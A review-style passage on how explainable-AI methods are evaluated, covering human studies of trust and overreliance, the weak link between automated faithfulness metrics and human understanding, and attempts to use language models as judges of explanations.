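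The last kind would probably rank highest in a study that measured only how convincing the explanations were, since people accept the most answers with it. But the third kind leads to the best decisions. Jin and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how closely an explanation's plausibility correlates with whether the model is right. Jin and colleagues did this for 16 attribution methods on brain scans and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

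They also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with the help of an AI and its heat maps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the surgeons gave the heat maps an average plausibility of 6.45 when their final grade matched the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. This fits the assumption that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, but the evidence is indirect. A surgeon may reach the same grade as the AI independently, and one who already thinks the AI is wrong may rate its heat map lower for that reason.

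Jin and colleagues accept that people find plausible explanations easier to understand, but point out that an implausible explanation can also be clear. If a heat map and its caption show that the model recognised a bee by the flower beneath it, users can easily follow the explanation and see that something is wrong with the model. Jin and colleagues also accept that training a model to use the features people use may make it more accurate, but this wouldn't make the explanation method any better at revealing what a model does.

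Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure something close to what Jin and colleagues ask for. They divide cases into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader without the justification would have judged it correctly. The score is the rate at which readers who see the justification judge answers correctly, averaged with equal weight over the four groups. If readers accept every answer, the score is 0.5, however accurate the model is. In a test with competition mathematics problems, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The students were already good at the task, so the justifications had little to add. In larger tests, where language models stood in for readers, justifications from more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder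 to spot.

### Explainability and reported trust

Many developers add explanations to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 0.194.) Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

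Results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of that variation to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the system, the explanation and the people, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

The paper has other weaknesses. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies without statistical indicators, but they describe 30 of the 90 studies as using interviews and observation to measure trust. The other 60 used surveys and questionnaires. The analysis mainly concerns AI that doesn't generate text, so it may not apply to language models that give arguments for their answers. A larger correlation would be no more reassuring, because the analysis doesn't separate trust in reliable systems from trust in unreliable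 ones. Atf and Lewis advise designers to prioritize trustworthiness, which they can control, over trust.

### When explanations increase overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Trust ratings can't reveal either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that recorded what people did with right and wrong advice. In 20 of them, participants answered first, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. This design separates participants who already agreed with the AI from those who switched to its answer.

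Even better decisions can be misleading if the AI is much more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews in which people alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that made participants accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, with about 100 completing each condition. In the first two tasks, participants decided whether reviews were positive, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Every participant with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted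 words for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

On beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence alone on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

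Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, participants who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who kept seeing obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

(Participants who saw only the answer and confidence also beat both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jin and colleagues, because these participants could use the AI's confidence and their own reading to decide when to accept its answer.)

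### When explanations reduce it

Vasconcelos and colleagues got the opposite result with mazes. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study compared small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and large (50 × 50) mazes. Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated reduction was 1.74 in large mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in small ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The second study gave some participants the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than participants who saw the highlights, and about as much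 as those who got no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by how much effort each choice takes. A person can accept the suggestion without effort, solve the maze alone, or check the explanation. In a small maze, checking saves little work compared with solving it alone. In a large one, following a coloured line is far easier than finding the way, but following a long list of directions is not. Overreliance also fell when the payment for a correct maze rose from $0.01 to $0.50. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

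The same account may explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were so easy that an explanation saved little effort, and that the arguments about logic questions were too hard to check.

But the highlighted path is an unusual explanation because it lets anyone check the answer by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. It reveals nothing about how a model reached the answer, since the paths were drawn by a program without a model. Highlighted words in a review don't offer a similar check, so a reader can find them convincing or unconvincing without learning whether the AI is right. The maze studies show that people can catch an AI's mistakes when an explanation exposes them, which is a different benefit from faithfulness.

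Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. In those where an explanation adds reasons but no easy way to check them, people tend to accept more answers or become more confident:

- He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge loan applications with an AI's advice. Participants who could ask for explanations in conversation reported more trust than those with a dashboard of charts. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a version that used a language model to hold the conversation made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do.
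- In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose all the same.
- Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved decisions, but by making people follow the advice more often, without helping them to tell good advice from bad.

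Material that people can check, by contrast, tends to reduce their reliance on an AI. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers about documents. Explanations by a language model increased their reliance on the AI, while passages retrieved from the document reduced it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources, and visible contradictions within an explanation, were associated with less overreliance.

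Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis list these measures and second opinions among the methods that helped, and attributions, examples and displays of uncertainty as having no clear effect. Twenty of their 22 studies used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise, so doctors or loan officers may respond differently.

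### How rarely researchers ask

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the total.

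The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases didn't include "user study", a very common name for such experiments. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the figure at 11% for more recent conference papers. Suh and colleagues say that even if their count were ten times too low, 93% of papers would still have no human test.

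The quality of the 128 studies is a separate problem. Many asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Questions like these measure plausibility at best. Thirteen of the studies didn't report how many people took part.

### What people can see that formulas can't

Human judgement is still necessary, because explanations are for people. An explanation that its readers misunderstand has failed, even if it scores well on a faithfulness metric. Only a study with people can detect that failure or show whether an explanation helps a doctor catch an error.

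People also know things about the world that the formulas leave out. Bansal and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. Medical experts who saw the model's explanation suspected something was wrong. Such a pattern could arise in hospital records if, for example, doctors treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely wait would put those patients in danger.

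A faithfulness metric would not have flagged the problem, because the explanation accurately showed that the model treated asthma as a good sign. An overlap metric might even have scored the explanation highly, since a doctor would also mark asthma as relevant. The experts noticed the problem because the explanation was implausible. Their judgement was useful because they could directly read what the model had learned. It was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor. If a separate program had written a more sensible reason, the same experts would have had nothing to object to.

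## Do automated scores predict what people understand or can use?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so a formula that predicted their results would save a lot of work. Researchers often write as if they had such a formula. Of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit of explanations, but few included a user study. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that advise people how to reverse a decision, counts how many features the advice changes, on the grounds that changing fewer is simpler to think about and to do. The count can't test whether people find such advice simpler.

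Four studies have looked for a link between computed or known properties of explanations and what people get from them. Two measured how well participants could predict a model's behaviour, one collected ratings, and one recorded decisions, confidence and clarity.

### Predicting an image classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) is the largest and earliest of the four studies. It had 1,150 participants learn to predict the output of image classifiers. Participants first studied images alongside the classifier's answers and heat maps from one of six attribution methods, then predicted its answers for new images without heat maps. The explanations could therefore help only by teaching them something about the classifier. For comparison, some participants saw no explanations, and others saw maps that contained no information about the model,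 in case any map at all made people look more carefully.

In one of the three tasks, the classifier had learned a biased shortcut. In another, it sorted leaves that untrained people can't tell apart. In the third, participants had to anticipate its mistakes on ordinary photographs. Which explanation methods helped depended on the task, and none helped with the photographs.

Colin and colleagues compared these results with deletion and insertion scores, which track the model's output as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance, and with a third metric called μFidelity. μFidelity is the correlation, across many random sets of pixels, between the total attribution of each set and the fall in the output when that set is removed. All three metrics poorly predicted how much a method helped people. On some datasets, people tended to make worse predictions with methods that had better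 faithfulness scores.

The comparison has little statistical power, however many people took part, because each method counts as only one data point. With six methods in a task, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance.

A smaller experiment, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It tested three kinds of heat map on 166 people. GradCAM helped participants most in working out what the model was doing, but guided backpropagation had the best automated scores. Participants trusted and liked all three about equally. Guided backpropagation is the method whose maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

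### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

*CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses four common metrics for counterfactual explanations. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the model's output to the desired one. Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. Sparsity is the share of features that change (other papers use the number of features). The fourth, which *CEL* calls plausibility, measures how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of the data. It doesn't involve anyone's opinion of the explanation.

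These metrics can conflict. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and wants to borrow £10,000. One counterfactual raises the income by £6,000. Another raises it by £2,000 and cuts the loan by £1,000. If distance is the sum of each change divided by that feature's range in the data, and the ranges are £60,000 for income and £20,000 for loans, the distances are 6/60 = 0.10 and 2/60 + 1/20 ≈ 0.083. The income-only counterfactual is sparser, but the other one is closer. Neither metric measures whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to borrow less.

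*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compares seven metrics with people's ratings.

| Metric | What it computes | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | More changes |
| Proximity | Distance from the original input | A larger change |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples | Less like the training data |
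| Diversity | How little the changed features tell about one another | More independent changes |
| Oracle score | Product of the probabilities that two models give to the new class | Stronger agreement on the new class |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class | More typical of the new class |
| Completeness | Share of the top five features' SHAP importance that belongs to changed features | Changes affect more important features |

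The study used 85 counterfactual explanations for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels, or predicted heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The study measured only participants' opinions of whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers into one quality score.

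Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with this quality score, at 0.307. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Results within single datasets were quite different. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with several of the ratings. In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

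The near-zero overall figures may therefore hide real relationships that run in opposite directions and cancel out, or ones that are only modest. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.50 or more. Raters also agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable, which pulls every correlation towards zero. But the study tested 126 correlations, across seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets, and about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably reply that a metric good enough to stand in for people would show a large effect. The study does count against using any of the seven metrics as a substitute for asking people, but it can't rule out a weaker link.

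The direction of the correlations is less certain than their size. Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom results to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

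They also tested whether the metrics predict ratings better in combination. They tried all 127 possible sets of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and checked each model on explanations it had not been fitted to. Most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average would. Random forests did best. When they predicted satisfaction in the heart disease data, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. With so few explanations, a model with seven inputs easily fits noise, so the metrics could together hold information about the ratings that these models missed. Noise probably also makes the 33% too high, since it is the best of 127 attempts.

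Results are similar when people choose between counterfactuals. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of suggestions for a refused loan applicant. People chose the suggestion with the shorter distance from the applicant's current details about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested a distance weighted by how hard they thought each change would be. They used only pairs on which the weighted distance favoured the other suggestion, so it matched the remaining 36% or so of choices. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

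In a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's weights and the largest change that person would accept. This model predicted 84% of choices. The gain suggests that the plain distance fails partly because it treats each change as equally hard for everyone. In a study of 362 people, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) found no correlation between the distance and whether people accepted the advice. People were most willing to act on the advice at the shortest distance, and their willingness was roughly constant beyond that. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) wrote in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked these measures of effort both by computation and with people.

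### Setting the correctness of an explanation

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter*, also from March 2026, Baer, Zhang and colleagues built explanations with a known degree of correctness instead of estimating how faithful the explanations were. They then measured how well 200 people could predict an AI's decisions from them.

The simulated AI classified wavy lines of 200 points by whether a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) had been added along a 30-point stretch. The rest of each line had random peaks and valleys of much the same size, so people could hardly pick out the right one by eye. A heat map marked where to look, but participants still had to notice whether the marked stretch went up or down, and nobody told them that the AI's decision depended on this. They had 20 practice trials, with the AI's decision shown after each, and then 20 test trials with heat maps but no feedback.

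Baer and colleagues showed one group heat maps that highlighted the whole relevant stretch. For the other groups, they shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. At 55%, the highlight was 13 or 14 points out of place. They kept its colour, size and smoothness the same for all groups.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average share of correct predictions (chance = .500) | Participants who described the rule correctly |
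|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the data rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated fall was 6.6 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7), so a mild error in an explanation might make predictions much worse or not affect them.

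Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer heat maps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Even among the 23 who predicted well, only 12 described the AI's rule correctly, while nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern.

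As the heat maps became less correct, participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group as a whole performed barely above chance. Among people who saw fully correct heat maps, ratings of the explanation correlated with performance at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of these correlations were near zero.

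Every group had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a map with 55% correctness is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a highlight in slightly the wrong place, on one simple rule. Real attribution methods may fail in messier ways, and nobody knows where they would fall on this scale. The unresolved gap between 85% and 100% correctness may matter most to someone choosing between two leading methods.

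### Shapley values in case reviews

The fourth study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), is closest to real work. It compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for absent features. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 people judged whether each case was a risk and said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The cases came from five datasets, on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Explanations always appeared in the same layout, with the model's score, a bar chart of the four most important features and short written reasons. For comparison, some reviews had no explanation.

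The table gives the automated scores beside the human outcomes. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average over all the explanations.

| What stands in for absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy, odds ratio | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
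|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from a random real case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Real values, each drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
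| Values from a counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest was 1.19, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

The two variants that people found most confusing were zero, which had the best deletion score, and cases with scores in a chosen range, which had the best insertion score. The variant they found clearest had an average deletion score and tied for the worst insertion score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed the reviews case by case, allowing for difficulty and experience, and found no standard metric positively linked to clarity or confidence. They report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary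 to the usual assumption that people prefer short ones. But the screen showed four features for every variant, so participants saw little of the difference between sparse and dense explanations.

Three variants clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. If half of the reviewers would have reported strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. A fourth variant's odds ratio of 1.30 is borderline, and the other four are small enough to be chance. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes the rise in confidence as consistent. The paper warns of a risk of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine too readily. The worry is reasonable, but people who feel surer of the same decisions have not necessarily accepted more bad advice.

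The abstract also mentions professional analysts, but only five of the 37 participants were professionals. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though a finding that explanations didn't improve decisions is unlikely to help sell them.

### Bad metrics, bad judges or different things?

These results have three possible explanations. The metrics may not measure faithfulness, or people may be poor judges of what they have understood. It may also be that the metrics and the human judgements both measure what they are supposed to, and differ because faithfulness and human understanding are different things.

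A weak correlation between scores and ratings can't decide between these readings. Between the score and the rating there are three links. The score may or may not track how correct the explanation really is, correctness may or may not produce understanding, and people's ratings may or may not reflect how much they understand. If each step depends only on the one before and the relationships are linear, the overall correlation is the product of the three:

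| Reading | Score and correctness | Correctness and understanding | Understanding and rating | Score and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The metrics are poor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| People are poor judges | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| They measure different things | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

In this invented example, a researcher who has only the last column can't tell the rows apart. Real studies are even harder to interpret, because changing the attribution method also changes how the explanation looks. If more faithful heat maps are also more scattered, and scattered maps confuse people, faithfulness could help understanding and still have a zero or negative correlation with it. Baer and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain the negative results of Colin and colleagues.

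To separate the readings, a researcher has to set the correctness of the explanations directly, keep everything else the same, and assign people to the explanations at random. Any difference in performance between the groups is then due to correctness, and the researcher doesn't need a metric to estimate it. A researcher who measures both performance and ratings can also see how ratings relate to understanding. Of the four studies, only the one by Baer and colleagues does this. They cite three earlier experiments that also manipulated correctness, in which plainly wrong explanations led to worse decisions. But those experiments compared only right with wrong explanations, on tasks where people could often spot the errors themselves, and they measured the decisions people made with the AI's help, not what they understood about it.

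In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, correctness affected understanding, but more than half of the people with perfect heat maps still failed to reach 80% accuracy. A faithful heat map shows which parts of the input the model used, but the reader still has to work out what pattern the model detected there. Faithfulness is also separate from robustness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) trained image classifiers to rely on the intended part of a picture. One training method made the models more robust when a misleading shortcut changed, but lowered the faithfulness scores of their explanations.

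There is good evidence that people misjudge their own understanding. Baer and colleagues observed this directly, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations of single decisions gave people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding. This may explain part of what Liedeker and colleagues found, but it can't explain the results of Colin and colleagues, who checked predictions against the classifier's real output rather than relying on anyone's opinion.

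The main argument against the metrics is that they disagree with one another. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found this disagreement again, as two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that deletion and insertion scores also depend on how large the altered pieces are and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. Baer and colleagues don't test the link between scores and correctness, because they had no real model on which to compute a deletion score. The missing experiment would use a real model with a known mechanism, give people explanations of controlled correctness, and compute the usual metrics on the same explanations.

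All three readings therefore seem partly right, and how much each explains probably differs from study to study. Nobody designed deletion scores to predict understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of the measurement of faithfulness altogether, and on their view a gap between the scores and people's understanding is no defect. This supports using the metrics to test faithfulness, but it doesn't support a developer who cites a better deletion score as a reason to expect that users will understand more. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) conclude that whether people can understand a model has to be measured and can't be inferred.

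The controlled experiment also didn't test accurate explanations of a mistaken AI, which matter a great deal for trust. The simulated AI was always right, so a heat map that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. In contrast, an accurate explanation of the pneumonia model described a dangerous mistake, because the model treated asthma as a good sign. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which none of the four studies did, to find out whether people notice bad reasoning when an explanation accurately shows it.

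## Can a language model judge explanations in place of people?

Studies with people are slow, and formulas predict their results poorly. A language model might avoid both problems, because it can read explanations written for people and rate thousands of them in a day. Some researchers ask a model for the ratings people would have given. Others ask it to predict something from an explanation, then check the prediction.

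### Learning to imitate human raters

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a scoring model called PASTA to predict how people would rate explanations of image classifiers (*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*). They first had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale. Some explanations were heat maps, and others listed the concepts a classifier had used. The questions included whether the explanation matched how the rater would have explained the label and whether it was easy to understand.

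To score a heat map, PASTA's software lays it over the image and passes the combined image to an existing vision-language model, which turns it into a list of numbers. A small network, trained on the human ratings, converts this list and the class label into a predicted rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the network on images and explanation methods that they left out of its training.

The best version's predictions of whether an explanation matched the rater's own had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single rater's answers had a correlation of 0.84, though this is slightly inflated because the rater's own answer helps determine the most common one. For ease of understanding, the best correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.72 for a single rater.

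Even a perfect imitation of the raters would share their limitation, because PASTA can't detect what the classifier relied on. Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried using the score to produce explanations. They started with RISE, which covers an image with random masks and favours those that keep the class probability high, and changed it to favour masks with a high PASTA score. For one image, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. For another, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and the faithfulness score hardly changed.

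Kazmierczak and colleagues warn against optimising explanations for human preference alone, because the resulting explanation may not reflect what the classifier does. Choosing among finished explanations seems less risky. When they picked the heat map with the highest PASTA score for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods.

### Asking a general-purpose model for ratings

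Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, asked GPT-5.4 for ratings without training it first. In each prompt, they told the model to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and gave it an explanation of a prediction. They asked it to rate the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (how far the explanation helps someone take the right next step) and faithfulness. They collected 17,252 sets of ratings.

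GPT-5.4 had little basis for rating faithfulness, because it couldn't run the predictive model or look inside it. The prompts did name the type of model and the explanation method, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. SHAP, for example, scored 2.23 points higher than LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case. GPT-5.4 may have been repeating descriptions of the two methods from its training text. Ratings that depend so heavily on the method are also little help in deciding which of two SHAP explanations is faithful.

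Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these ratings with automated metrics for SHAP and LIME. The ratings had a correlation of −.127 with a deletion score, for which a higher value was better, and .749 with rank stability, which measures whether the order of the features stays the same after small changes to the input. But a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Fleischhauer and colleagues add that SHAP was generally both more stable than LIME and rated more faithful, so the high correlation may partly reflect the difference between the two methods.

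Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the language-model ratings with those of 48 people, who rated explanations of predictions about one telecoms customer. The main comparison used four explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gives 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's ratings across these pairs was .693, which the researchers call strong.

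Pooling the eight qualities can make agreement look much better than it is, because some qualities get higher ratings than others. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's average rating was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, the pairs will line up even when the model can't tell a better explanation from a worse one. Here is an invented example with two qualities:

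| Explanation | Clarity, people | Clarity, model | Actionability, people | Actionability, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 5.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| D | 5.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

People prefer A and the model prefers D on both qualities, and the rank correlation within each quality is −1. Across all eight pairs of explanation and quality, the correlation is +0.52. With eight qualities, it would be 0.97 even if people and the model still ranked the explanations in opposite orders on every quality, provided that they put the qualities in the same order and the ratings for different qualities never overlapped.

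In the real data, the correlations within single qualities ranged from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −.894 for actionability. Each is based on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. The .693 correlation may therefore mostly reflect agreement about which qualities deserve high ratings. It is still unknown whether GPT-5.4 and people prefer the same explanations.

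Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Fleischhauer and colleagues gave 9,988 of the prompts to two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4's ratings of how understandable an explanation was overall had a correlation of .673 with Claude's and .183 with Mistral's, while Claude's and Mistral's were unrelated (−.015). Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and people to check the results.

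### Do other judges match people?

Two other studies from 2026 found no reliable match between the judgements of language models and those of people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. They asked 48 people and several language-model judges how trustworthy and coherent the explanations of full-size and quantized models were. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant.

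Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges responded to surface features such as fluency and length. The task was also hard because the explanations differed little in quality. For counterfactual explanations, people's ratings fell by only 1.3% with quantization. A judge that misses such small differences might still detect a terrible explanation.

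In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested language models as judges of explanations, using human-rights cases. A classifier predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two explanation methods extracted the phrases that seemed to drive the prediction. One legal expert also extracted passages, and another decided whether each set of extracts supported the outcome and was sufficient to reach it. Three language models then answered the same questions.

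Namazov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The values ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest value had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.71, because the test used only 30 sets of extracts from ten cases. The test also relied on a single expert's opinion, and it used open models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

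*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports a better match between human and model judgements, on explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a software background and three language models marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria.

| Criterion | Judges' average agreement with people | Share of human answers that were "pass" |
|---|---|---|
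| Identifies the problem | 0.862 | 0.910 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 0.743 | 0.781 |
| Suggests useful next steps | 0.875 | 0.903 |
| Is brief | 0.579 | 0.583 |

In the study by Porbeck and colleagues, the language model judges agreed with people less often on all four criteria than a program that answered "pass" every time would have. After a correction for chance, the published figures imply an average kappa below 0.1 for the judges on each criterion. Porbeck and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three.

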